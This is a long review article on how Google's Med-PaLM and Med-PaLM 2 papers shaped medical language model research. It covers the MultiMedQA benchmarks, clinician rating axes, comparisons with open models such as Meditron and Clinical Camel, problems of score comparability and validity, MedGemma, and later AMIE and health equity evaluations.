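# The influence of Vivek Natarajan's Med-PaLM work on medical language model research

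## What the Med-PaLM papers introduced

Med-PaLM is a large language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) that Google adapted to answer medical questions. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a preprint in December 2022, and *Nature* published a revised version the following July (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023). *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, Med-PaLM 2, as a preprint in May 2023, and *Nature Medicine* published an enlarged version in January 2025 (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Several numbers differ between the preprints and the journal versions, so it matters which version a later author has read.

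Vivek Natarajan, a research scientist at Google, is the last-named author on all four papers. The first preprint lists thirty authors. It credits the first three, Karan Singhal, Shekoofeh Azizi and Tao Tu, with equal contributions, and the last two, Alan Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, with "equal leadership". The Med-PaLM 2 paper also names Azizi as a leader, alongside Karthikesalingam and Natarajan. The contributions statement in *Nature Medicine* lists Natarajan alongside others under design, data, technical implementation and the evaluation framework.

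Biographies describe Natarajan's role more loosely than the papers' author notes do. Google Research's *Vivek Natarajan*, his staff page, calls him "the lead researcher behind Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2" and lists him as co-leader of the conversational medical system AMIE. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Vivek Natarajan*, a teaching biography, describes him as leading the Google "moonshot" behind the model. Yet Google Research's *Shekoofeh Azizi* calls Azizi "one of the research leads" of the same series, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Google’s Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM2 with Vivek Natarajan*, a podcast interview from May 2023, introduced Natarajan as "one of the lead authors". The podcast's wording fits the author notes best, since he was one of two leaders on the first paper and one of three on the second.

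### Seven question sets under one name

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed scoring method that lets researchers compare models. Medical benchmarks before Med-PaLM mostly counted correct multiple-choice answers or automatically scored written replies by their similarity to a reference text. Singhal and colleagues considered this too limited for medicine and assembled a broader collection, MultiMedQA, from seven datasets, six of which already existed.

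Four of the six datasets are multiple choice. MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with four or five options each. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each of PubMedQA's 500 test questions comes with the abstract of a research article and is answered yes, no or maybe. The last dataset is drawn from MMLU, a general exam spanning 57 subjects. The team used six of them: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology.

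The two remaining older sets contain open questions that require long-form written answers. LiveQA holds questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA holds 674 consumer questions about drugs. Both come with reference answers, but the team set these aside because some came from librarians or automated tools. Clinicians instead wrote new answers to a sample of the questions. Dina Demner-Fushman of the National Library of Medicine, who had helped build both sets, is thanked in the preprint and listed as an author in *Nature*.

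HealthSearchQA is the only new dataset. The team searched for a list of medical conditions and their symptoms, then collected the common questions that the search engine publicly displays for those terms, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" The dataset has 3,375 questions in the preprint by Singhal and colleagues and 3,173 in the *Nature* version, so either number may appear in other sources. Unlike questions from a consultation, these include no details about a patient, such as age or medical history. The dataset also has no answers, so researchers must decide what a good answer looks like and who should judge it before they can score a model.

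### The exam score and the model it belongs to

Flan-PaLM, not Med-PaLM, achieved the best-known exam result in the first paper, 67.6% on MedQA. Flan-PaLM is a general model that Google had trained to follow many kinds of instructions. It has 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The previous best was 50.3%, from a much smaller model trained on biomedical papers.

Part of that gain came from how the team prompted the model. Singhal and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% on MedQA with five solved examples in the prompt, and the score was the same when the examples spelled out their reasoning. The rise to 67.6% came from self-consistency, in which the team sampled eleven separate chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common final answer. On PubMedQA, however, self-consistency lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 75.2%. Answers with more agreement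 among samples tended to be correct more often. In a run with 41 samples per question, withholding the 45% of MedQA answers with the least agreement raised accuracy on the rest to 82.5%.

Med-PaLM addressed a different problem, Flan-PaLM's poor long-form answers. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Adjusting all 540 billion parameters would have been expensive, and answers written by clinicians were scarce. So the team froze the model and trained only a "soft prompt", 100 numerical vectors placed in front of every input, with 1.84 million trainable numbers in total. Five clinicians wrote the example answers and discarded questions they could not answer well, leaving 40 examples according to the preprint and 65 according to the *Nature* version. A clinician then ranked sample outputs to choose among the candidate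 models.

Singhal and colleagues state in *Nature* that they had not finished analysing how this tuning affects multiple-choice accuracy. In a side experiment in the preprint, they tuned a separate variant on multiple-choice examples, and it reached 67.2% on MedQA, about level with untuned Flan-PaLM. That variant probably caused a confusion in the next paper, where Singhal and colleagues credit Med-PaLM with 67.2% and with being the first model to exceed the exam's pass mark, then a page later say Flan-PaLM was the first. The claimed improvement of "over 19%" for Med-PaLM 2 also depends on the 67.2% figure.

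### Fourteen questions about a written answer

To rate long-form answers, the team wrote twelve questions for clinicians and two for lay people, which together formed the evaluation axes. They started from a scheme that Feng and colleagues had published in 2022 for machine-written health text, and took from it the items on comprehension, recall and reasoning. They added items on agreement with scientific consensus, harm, omissions and bias after focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India. Three clinicians then rated the same 25 question-and-answer pairs from each dataset, and the team revised the wording and instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. The severity grades for harm follow a format that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality designed for incidents during care. Singhal and colleagues warn that this format may not remain valid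 for answers that people read at home.

The preprint includes Med-PaLM's answer to the HealthSearchQA question "How can I stop diarrhoea?" In outline, the answer is that treatment depends on the cause, since an infection may need antibiotics and food poisoning may only need time, and that the reader should drink fluids, replace salts with foods such as bananas and salted crisps, and see a doctor if the diarrhoea is severe or lasting. The right-hand column below illustrates how a rater might apply each axis to this answer and does not contain ratings from the study.

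| Axis | What the rater decides | Illustration: the diarrhoea answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Aligned, opposed, or no consensus exists | Aligned; fluids are standard advice |
| Extent of possible harm | From none up to death, if someone acts on it | Mild, such as a needless course of antibiotics |
| Likelihood of possible harm | How probable that harm is | Low |
| Correct comprehension, recall and reasoning (three axes) | Whether there is any evidence of each | Yes to all three; treatment follows from cause |
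| Incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning (three axes) | Whether there is any evidence of each | Perhaps in reasoning; food poisoning is often an infection too |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | Whether anything should not be there | Arguably the antibiotics line, as many cases are viral |
| Missing content | Whether anything important is absent | Yes; no mention of blood in the stool |
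| Possibility of bias | Whether anything is wrong for one group of patients | Salted crisps do not suit a baby |
| User intent (lay) | How well the answer addresses the question | Directly |
| Helpfulness (lay) | Whether the reader can draw a conclusion or next step | Helpful; it includes when to see a doctor |

Correct and incorrect reasoning are separate axes because one long answer can contain both. The axes still leave much to judgement, since two competent doctors could disagree about the antibiotics line and about whether it belongs under reasoning, content or harm.

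### What the raters found

For the study, the team drew 140 questions, 100 from HealthSearchQA and 20 each from LiveQA and MedicationQA. Each question had three answers, one each from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a clinician. Nine other clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source, with one clinician rating each answer. Five lay people in India rated the answers' relevance and helpfulness. The figures below come from Singhal and colleagues' paper in *Nature*.

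| Share of answers that raters judged to… | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| risk some harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| show correct recall of knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| contain biased information | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
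| be helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Training a prefix on a few dozen examples was enough to bring the model's answers to the clinicians' level on agreement with consensus and potential for harm. The tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned one on inappropriate or incorrect content, but the difference was fewer than four answers in 140 and could easily be chance. Its gap from the clinicians was about 24 answers, which is unlikely to be chance. The team's explanation is that tuning taught the model to write longer answers, which omit less but leave more room for error.

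The preprint's breakdown makes the results on this axis look more serious. Singhal and colleagues report that 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers had inappropriate or incorrect content of great clinical significance, while none of the clinicians' answers did. Yet raters thought only about 6% of Med-PaLM's answers could lead to any harm. These two results are hard to reconcile, and because each answer had only one rater, it is impossible to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the answers and how much from the rater.

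### Med-PaLM 2: rankings, hostile questions and a hospital pilot

Med-PaLM 2 uses a newer base model, PaLM 2, and conventional fine-tuning on the training portions of five MultiMedQA sets, so the collection now served for training as well as testing. For multiple-choice questions, the team added "ensemble refinement", in which the model writes eleven reasoned answers, then takes them all as input and writes a revised answer. It repeats the revision 33 times, and the most common result becomes the final answer. With this method, the main model scored 85.4% on MedQA. The headline 86.5% came from another version, which was fine-tuned on MedQA alone, was not adapted to consumer questions, and was not the model whose written answers physicians later rated. GPT-4-base, an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4, had reached 86.1%, about five fewer correct answers out of 1,273. Leakage from the training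 text seems to have been a small factor, since Singhal and colleagues found long overlapping passages for only 12 of the MedQA questions.

On the original 140 questions, now with three raters for each new answer, the written answers from Med-PaLM 2, Med-PaLM and physicians were rated much alike. The authors call the comparison largely underpowered because it had too few questions to detect differences of the size they saw. The preprint listed three axes on which Med-PaLM 2 beat Med-PaLM, but none of these differences remained significant after the *Nature Medicine* version corrected for multiple comparisons.

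For Med-PaLM 2, the team used pairwise ranking. Physicians saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one on each of nine axes, with ties allowed. The team also enlarged the sample to 1,066 questions, most of them from HealthSearchQA. Physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those written by other physicians on eight of the nine axes. They rated the model's answer better on agreement with medical consensus in 72.9% of comparisons and the physician's in 11.8%. They thought the physician's answer was more likely to cause harm in 44.5% of comparisons and the model's in 6.7%. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content, where they judged the model's answer worse in 26.6% of comparisons and the physician's in 14.1%. The first study had found the same weakness.

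Answer length complicates these comparisons. On the 140-question set, the median Med-PaLM 2 answer was 794 characters long and the median physician answer was 337.5. Singhal and colleagues concede that longer answers may have earned better ratings. In one published example, the models were asked whether incontinence can be cured. Med-PaLM gave three sentences on treatment and said a cure depends on the cause, while Med-PaLM 2 made similar points at about twice the length. Med-PaLM 2's answer was ranked better on every axis except bias, where the two tied. The shorter answer was even judged more inaccurate or irrelevant and more likely to do harm, though it is hard to see what in the text would justify either judgment. A general preference for the fuller answer seems to have influenced the rankings across the axes. If that happened often, the eight wins are much weaker evidence than eight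 independent findings would be.

The second paper also introduced 240 adversarial questions, written to draw out harmful or biased answers. Of these, 58 cover topics such as drug use, suicide and medical misinformation, and 182 concern health equity, including access to care and living conditions. Four physicians rated each answer. They judged 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to have a low likelihood of harm, compared with 79.4% for Med-PaLM, and Med-PaLM 2 also scored higher on every other axis. The reported comparison did not include answers written by physicians.

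Only the journal version includes the bedside pilot. Between 2017 and 2018, specialists at Stanford had sent questions arising from patient care to a consultation service, and clinicians picked 20 that an outsider could answer without the hospital's own records. Med-PaLM 2 drafted an answer to each, split it into claims, searched for sources on each claim, and wrote a new answer from summaries of what it found, without seeing the draft again. A specialist and a generalist physician also answered each question. Specialist raters preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time. With one specialist rater per question, that is 13 questions out of 20, a split that would often occur by chance. The eleven generalist raters had no clear preference between the two, and both groups of raters favoured the specialist's answer over the model's about 60% of the time. Singhal and colleagues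 present the exercise as a pilot, and its results are only preliminary.

### Limits the authors conceded

Singhal and colleagues call the rating form a pilot and say its axes are subjective and incomplete. Medical consensus changes over time and may not exist for groups that medicine has studied little. The form's single question on bias is not an assessment of fairness. All seven datasets are in English. Exam questions are also easier than clinical work, because the question writer has already gathered the facts and made sure that one option is best. In the second paper, they add that they did not test conversations of more than one turn, although the right response to a worried question is often another question. They also did not give the physicians a particular patient to write for, and they collected only one answer from each.

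Two years later, the form had still not been formally validated. Singhal and colleagues report high agreement between raters, above 0.8 on ten of the twelve clinician axes by Randolph's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are less reassuring than they seem, because raters agree almost automatically when nearly every answer passes. On a yes-or-no axis, two people ticking the favourable box at random 95% of the time would score about 0.81.

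Google published the questions and the wording of the axes but kept the model's weights and code closed, citing intellectual property, commercial considerations and the risks of unmonitored medical use. Outside researchers could reuse the tests but could not download the model. Some organisations did get access through Google. Singhal and colleagues mention research partners and healthcare organisations that were working with the company to validate MedLM, a version tuned further for particular uses such as drafting summaries.

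## Open and academic models scored against Med-PaLM

Within a year of the first Med-PaLM preprint, university groups released medical models that anyone could download, including PMC-LLaMA, Clinical Camel and Meditron. All three started from LLaMA or Llama-2, Meta's general open-weight models. The Clinical Camel and Meditron papers compare their models' exam scores with those of Google's models. The groups used only multiple-choice datasets from MultiMedQA, so their score tables leave out the consumer questions, including HealthSearchQA, the one dataset that the Med-PaLM team had created.

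### How three groups built and tested their models

In *PMC-LLaMA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) continued LLaMA's training on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 medical textbooks. They then trained it to follow medical instructions, using patient dialogues, facts from a medical database, and exam questions with explanations written by ChatGPT. The exam questions came from the training portions of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, the three datasets they also used to test the model. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% on MedQA, slightly below ChatGPT's 57.0%. The paper's headline claim that PMC-LLaMA surpasses ChatGPT rests on the other two tests.

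Wu and colleagues call Med-PaLM "the pinnacle of LLMs in the medical field" and complain that its code and data are closed. They attribute its performance to intensive instruction tuning. That describes Flan-PaLM better than Med-PaLM, for which clinicians supplied only a few dozen examples. They present their choice of tests as standard in the field and credit the creators of each dataset rather than MultiMedQA.

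In *Clinical Camel*, a Toronto group (Toma, Lawler and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 on a single graphics processor. The training data were 100,000 dialogues that a language model had generated from medical review articles, 4,000 MedQA training questions with explanations by GPT-4, and general chat conversations. The group tested the model on all four multiple-choice datasets in MultiMedQA, with the same six MMLU subjects, and on a sample US licensing exam. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.7% on MedQA, compared with 79.7% for Med-PaLM 2 in the same table.

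Toma and colleagues praise the Med-PaLM 2 study as "commendable for going beyond automated benchmarks", though they consider its 15 physicians and six lay raters a modest number. They object that nobody outside Google could check the results, because the model was not publicly available. They say that extensive human evaluation must come before any clinical use, but they did not evaluate Clinical Camel this way.

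Meditron, from the Swiss university EPFL, was the largest of these efforts. In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) continued training Llama-2 on 48 billion tokens (word fragments) of research papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each benchmark that had training questions, so the scores in a single row of their results come from different versions of the model. Their best result on the four-option form of MedQA was 70.2%. They cite PMC-LLaMA and both Med-PaLM papers for their choice of tests, and they follow the first Med-PaLM paper in using 500 PubMedQA questions, which is the clearest borrowing from Google's evaluation design in the three papers.

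### Why the scores are hard to compare

According to the Meditron paper's abstract, Meditron-70B outperforms Med-PaLM and comes within 10% of Med-PaLM 2. The 10% figure must be an average over several tests, because the gap on MedQA alone is more than 16 points. Like Toma and colleagues, the Meditron team copied the scores for Google's models from Google's papers, and the groups had prepared and prompted their models differently.

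| Model | MedQA score | Preparation for the test | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | Solved examples in the prompt | 11 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | Fine-tuning on MedQA's training questions | 44 |
| Clinical Camel-70B | 60.7% | Fine-tuning on 4,000 MedQA training questions, then five solved examples in the prompt | None; software compared the probabilities of the options |
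| Meditron-70B | 70.2% | Fine-tuning on similar exam questions with written explanations | 5 |

The claim that Meditron beat Med-PaLM relies on Google's 67.6% score, which is Flan-PaLM's, not Med-PaLM's. Meditron's lead over Flan-PaLM is 2.6 points, or about 33 questions out of 1,273, which could plausibly be chance. The lead also disappears under more similar conditions. With five solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning for the test, Meditron-70B scored 59.8% and Flan-PaLM 60.3%, which is still a good result for Meditron because it is about one-eighth the size.

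Some of the tests differ. Hernández Cano and colleagues used nine MMLU subjects, adding high school biology, virology and nutrition to the six in MultiMedQA. Wu and colleagues tested PMC-LLaMA on all 1,000 expert-labelled PubMedQA questions, while Google and the Meditron team used 500. On that smaller set, Meditron finished 0.2 points behind Med-PaLM 2, a difference of one question. The Meditron paper is also inconsistent about which form of MedQA Google used. According to a figure caption, Med-PaLM 2 has no four-option score, but according to a footnote on the next page, neither Google model has a five-option score.

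Clinical Camel shows how much the procedure matters, because two groups tested the same 70-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Toma and colleagues, no solved examples | Toma and colleagues, five solved examples | Hernández Cano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 53.4% | 60.7% | 56.8% with four options, 50.8% with five |
| MedMCQA | 47.0% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| PubMedQA | 74.3% | 77.9% | 67.0% |

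To get the 60.7%, Toma and colleagues put five solved questions before each test question. Their software calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer option and chose the highest, so the model could not give an invalid answer. They probably used the four-option version of the test, since the GPT-4 scores in the same table come from that version.

Hernández Cano and colleagues ran the model as downloaded, apparently without solved examples, and gave it their own instructions. They took the most probable next token from the model's whole vocabulary and checked it against the correct answer. Under that rule, a model can lose a mark by starting its response with a phrase instead of the answer letter. Solved examples make this less likely because they show the model the expected format.

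The missing examples seem to explain the MedMCQA result, which is within 0.3 points of Toma and colleagues' score without examples. They cannot fully explain the PubMedQA result, where the Meditron team's score is well below both of the others. On MedQA, the two groups' four-option scores differ by 3.9 points, which is more than Meditron's lead over Flan-PaLM. A ranking built from copied scores can therefore change with the prompt and the scoring software.

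### Whether medical training helped

Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from avoids many of these problems. Hernández Cano and colleagues fine-tuned and prompted plain Llama-2-70B in the same way as Meditron-70B. Llama averaged 69.2% and Meditron 72.0%. This is better evidence for medical training than any comparison with Google's models, but the benefit is small and uneven. Meditron scored 3.4 points higher than Llama on MedMCQA and 1.6 higher on PubMedQA, but 0.3 lower on MMLU. The average also counts MedQA twice, in four-option and five-option forms. Counting only the five-option form reduces the overall gain from 2.8 points to 1.9.

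The comparison without fine-tuning has a similar weakness. Meditron's average was 2.5 points higher than Llama-2's, but more than half of that difference came from PubMedQA, where Llama-2's score varied widely with the choice of solved examples. In the PMC-LLaMA study, adding research papers alone to the training of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its MedQA score only from 44.5% to 44.7%, and textbooks helped somewhat more.

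*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) controlled the comparison more tightly than earlier studies. It compared seven medical language models with their base models and accounted for statistical uncertainty. It also chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the medical model can put its base model at a disadvantage. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models did better than their base models in 12.1% of cases, tied in 49.8% and did significantly worse in 38.2%.

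The extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covers ten medical language models and adds questions about clinical notes. On those questions, the medical models won in 26.7% of cases and lost in 56.7%. Both versions study models further trained on public biomedical text, the method behind PMC-LLaMA and Meditron. Neither tests Med-PaLM's approach of tuning a model on answers written by clinicians, but both suggest that many reported gains from medical training came from uneven prompting or chance.

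### General models overtake Med-PaLM 2

OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose model, was already competitive when Med-PaLM 2 appeared. In the table by Toma and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA and Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% in a fairly even comparison, with each model shown five solved examples. Med-PaLM 2's best-known score depended on much more elaborate prompting.

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that more elaborate prompting could also raise GPT-4's scores. For each test question, their method, Medprompt, finds similar questions in the training set and adds them to the prompt, with reasoning that GPT-4 has written for them. GPT-4 then answers several times with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer. Shuffling the options reduces any bias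 towards a particular position, such as option A.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, with an error rate about a quarter lower than Med-PaLM 2's and no change to GPT-4's parameters. It also had the best score on all nine multiple-choice tests in MultiMedQA, counting each MMLU subject separately. The Microsoft team used Google's collection of tests to argue against Google's approach, but like the university groups, they competed on the older exam questions.

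Scores soon approached 100%. In 2024, a follow-up from Microsoft reported about 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In 2025, Wang, Hu and colleagues at Emory University reported 95.8% for GPT-5 in *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*. Neither model was built specifically for medicine. The newer model showed no visible gain on the test because there was little room left to improve.

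### Faulty questions, overlap and validity

Some of the remaining errors on MedQA are due to flaws in the exam questions. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Saab, Tu and colleagues, with Natarajan again as last author, introduced Google's Med-Gemini models and reported 91.1% on MedQA. They also had US physicians re-examine the test questions, and judged 7.4% unfit for evaluation. About 3.8% lacked necessary information, such as a figure missing from the text-only dataset, 2.9% had a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% were ambiguous.

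That amounts to roughly 94 faulty questions. A model that scores 96% misses only about 51 questions, so it must match the answer key on at least 43 of the faulty ones. It could do this legitimately, since a doctor can often answer without the missing figure, or because the questions and their answers were in its training text. The score doesn't show which explanation applies, so differences of a point or two between leading models are nearly meaningless.

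MedQA has been public since 2020, so its test questions may appear in a model's training data. Google checked Med-PaLM 2 for this overlap and found little. Hernández Cano and colleagues found no duplicates between the test and their extra set of questions with explanations. Outsiders cannot run the same check on a closed model without its training text. Tuning on a benchmark's official training questions is legitimate, but it teaches a model the style of the exam as well as the medicine.

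Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues object to the whole method in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), arguing that an exam score may not measure clinical ability even when the questions are sound and unseen. Construct validity is a term from psychology for evidence that a test measures what its users take it to measure. Licensing exams have some validity for people because candidates have also trained on wards under supervision, which a language model has not. The model builders largely accepted the point. Hernández Cano and colleagues advised against using Meditron in medical applications without further testing, including randomised trials, even though it had scored above the 60% that they cite as the human pass mark.

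Exam questions are still useful for screening models, because software can mark all 1,273 MedQA questions without a clinician. A model that fails most of them is unlikely to be worth having a doctor evaluate. The Meditron team used exam scores to choose among training mixtures for a small model. Adding a large amount of computer code to one mixture cut its average from 56.2% to 49.0%, while adding abstracts and guidelines raised it to 58.9%. They skipped further evaluation of one mixture that scored poorly but might have had other benefits, because expert opinions were "hard to collect". The same difficulty probably explains why so few model builders copied Med-PaLM's human ratings. MedQA still works as a screen for small or early models, but it no longer separates the best ones.

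### Google's open-weight MedGemma models

Google eventually responded to the complaint about access by releasing MedGemma, a family of medical models that outsiders can download. The first generation, from 2025, builds on Google's general Gemma 3 models and handles images as well as text. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) evaluates it on text tests that include MultiMedQA's four multiple-choice datasets, AfriMed-QA (a set of African medical questions), and AgentClinic (simulated consultations).

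The larger MedGemma text model, which has 27 billion parameters and could run on a hospital's own computers, scored 87.7% on MedQA, slightly above Med-PaLM 2's best score. According to Google Research's announcement, *MedGemma*, this is within three points of DeepSeek R1, a leading general open-weight model, and the MedGemma model costs about a tenth as much to run.

MedGemma's gains over its base models are much larger than Meditron's. According to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma an open source AI model suite for medical applications*, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scores 64.4% on MedQA against its base model's 50.7%, and the 27-billion-parameter version scores 87.7% against 74.9%. According to a copy of Google's model card on AlphaNeural, all the larger MedGemma model's results use test-time scaling, meaning extra computation while answering. If its base model was tested without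 test-time scaling, part of the larger model's gain comes from the extra computation and not from medical training.

*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, October 2026) reports gains over Gemma 3 that include 15.5 to 18.1% in classifying findings on chest X-rays and 10.8% on tests in which the model acts over several steps. MultiMedQA does not cover these abilities because it consists of single text questions.

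Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026. In *Introducing MedGemma 2*, Mohta and Golden (2026) present it as Google's most advanced open model for health. It builds on Gemma 4 and can query patient records and call outside tools. In *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, Faisal (2026) notes that it is open-weight but not open-source, since users must accept Google's terms and a list of prohibited uses. MedQA scores remain part of the publicity, and Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports 82.3% for the small model and 69.1% for its predecessor.

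Google also reports tests closer to clinical work. MedAgentBench tests tasks such as searching records and preparing medical orders, and MedCalc-Bench Verified tests calculations with clinical formulas. The results below come from *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報).

| Test | Small Gemma 4 | Small MedGemma 2 | Large Gemma 4 | Large MedGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
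| MedAgentBench | 48.7% | 53.3% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 37.9% | 59.1% | 66.2% | 72.8% |

Medical training improved both model sizes' scores on both tests, and the small model gained most on calculations. The small model's results also illustrate the validity problem, since it answers more than four in five exam questions correctly but completes only about half of the MedAgentBench tasks. In another test, both sizes scored above 94% when answering from medical documents supplied to them. Outsiders cannot repeat this test, even though they can download the model, because Google used internal data.

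## Human ratings, rubrics and patient studies after Med-PaLM

Written answers and consultations, unlike multiple-choice exams, need a judge. Since Med-PaLM, researchers have used doctors, actors, patients and, increasingly, other language models as judges. Much of the early work came from Natarajan's colleagues. Teams tend to reuse their own tools, so the colleagues' reuse of the evaluation axes is weaker evidence of influence than reuse by groups with no link to Google.

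### From one question about bias to six

The original form asked clinicians a single question about bias. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, expanded it into six. Singhal, Azizi and Karthikesalingam are among the authors, but Natarajan is not. The team started from the Med-PaLM form and revised it with physicians and health equity experts after studying where Med-PaLM 2 had failed. Raters now looked for:

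- information that is inaccurate for some groups
- neglect of some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- silence about the social causes of unequal health
- failure to challenge a prejudiced question
- a risk that some groups would be denied information or care

An answer about incontinence that covers only women who have given birth, for example, has the second fault, because men get it too.

The team used the six dimensions in three rating forms. One rates a single answer, one compares two answers to the same question, and one rates the answers to two questions that differ only in a detail such as the patient's race or country. They also assembled EquityMedQA, seven datasets with 4,619 examples meant to provoke biased answers. One of the seven is the set of 182 equity questions from the Med-PaLM 2 study.

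Across 17,099 ratings, how often raters reported bias depended heavily on the questions and on who the raters were. Health equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to EquityMedQA but in only 3.0% of its answers to the ordinary consumer questions in HealthSearchQA, so a test on consumer questions alone would have missed most of the bias. On a mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22.0%, while consumers reported it more often than either group.

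Agreement between raters was modest by Randolph's kappa, on which the Med-PaLM 2 team had reported high agreement, and poor by Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure. Most raters missed some errors. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Pfohl and colleagues also found more bias with the new forms than with the single question, but they concede that some raters may have marked poor answers as biased because the new forms covered only bias.

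### From single answers to consultations

AMIE, the conversational system that Natarajan co-leads, needed a different kind of test because it has to ask questions as well as answer them. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, with Natarajan as last author, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) borrowed the format of a clinical skills exam in which candidates see actors playing patients. The actors played each of 159 scenarios twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors and three specialists per scenario then rated the conversations, and the specialists also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans.

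The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 axes, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), has only 149 scenarios. The ten missing from it appear to be those for patients with no worrying new diagnosis, which test whether a system raises false alarms.

AMIE and the physicians did not differ significantly on the two remaining specialist axes, which were whether the advice on escalating care was appropriate and whether the consultation was free of made-up information. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own conversations. AMIE therefore seems to have been better than the physicians at interpreting information from patients but no better at gathering it. The format may also have favoured AMIE, since doctors rarely hold consultations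 by text chat.

Tu and colleagues used few of the Med-PaLM axes in this study and adapted most of their scales from existing tools for assessing doctors, including a British clinical exam called PACES and a patient questionnaire. They kept the practice of blindly comparing a model with physicians on many separate axes. Later AMIE studies extended the consultation format. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* had actors make three visits per scenario, and *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) compared AMIE with physicians over video in 100 scenarios.

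The original axes are easier to recognise in a trial of AMIE as a doctor's assistant. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each case, one with AMIE's help and one without. Heart specialists who did not know which was which preferred the AMIE-assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They also answered yes-or-no questions about each assessment, most of which have a counterpart on the Med-PaLM form.

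| Med-PaLM axis | Question in the cardiology trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | Clinically significant errors | 13.1% with AMIE, 24.3% without |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | Extra content | No significant difference |
| Missing content | Missing content | 17.8% with AMIE, 37.4% without |
| Correct and incorrect reasoning | Clinical reasoning | Equivalent |
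| Possibility of bias | Demographic bias | Equivalent |

Natarajan and Karthikesalingam co-authored the trial, so its resemblance to Med-PaLM's evaluation probably comes from that earlier work. The trial does not use Med-PaLM's separate axes for consensus, comprehension, recall and the severity of harm.

Unlike earlier raters, the specialists judged a doctor's assessment made with the model's help, so the result depends partly on whether the doctor catches the model's mistakes. The cardiologists reported a hallucination (an invented finding) of likely clinical significance in 6.5% of cases. In one case AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. A rating of AMIE's first answer alone would have missed that correction. The trial used past records, so it could not test whether any patient did better.

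### Reuse outside the Med-PaLM team

*Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Online Patient Eye Care Questions* (2023) was an early independent study whose four rating criteria all correspond to Med-PaLM axes. Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues took 200 patient questions from an online forum where ophthalmologists had already replied, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Eight other ophthalmologists rated the answers for incorrect or inappropriate material, agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm, and extent of harm. The chatbot's answers were about as likely as the doctors' to contain incorrect or inappropriate material (ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.10).

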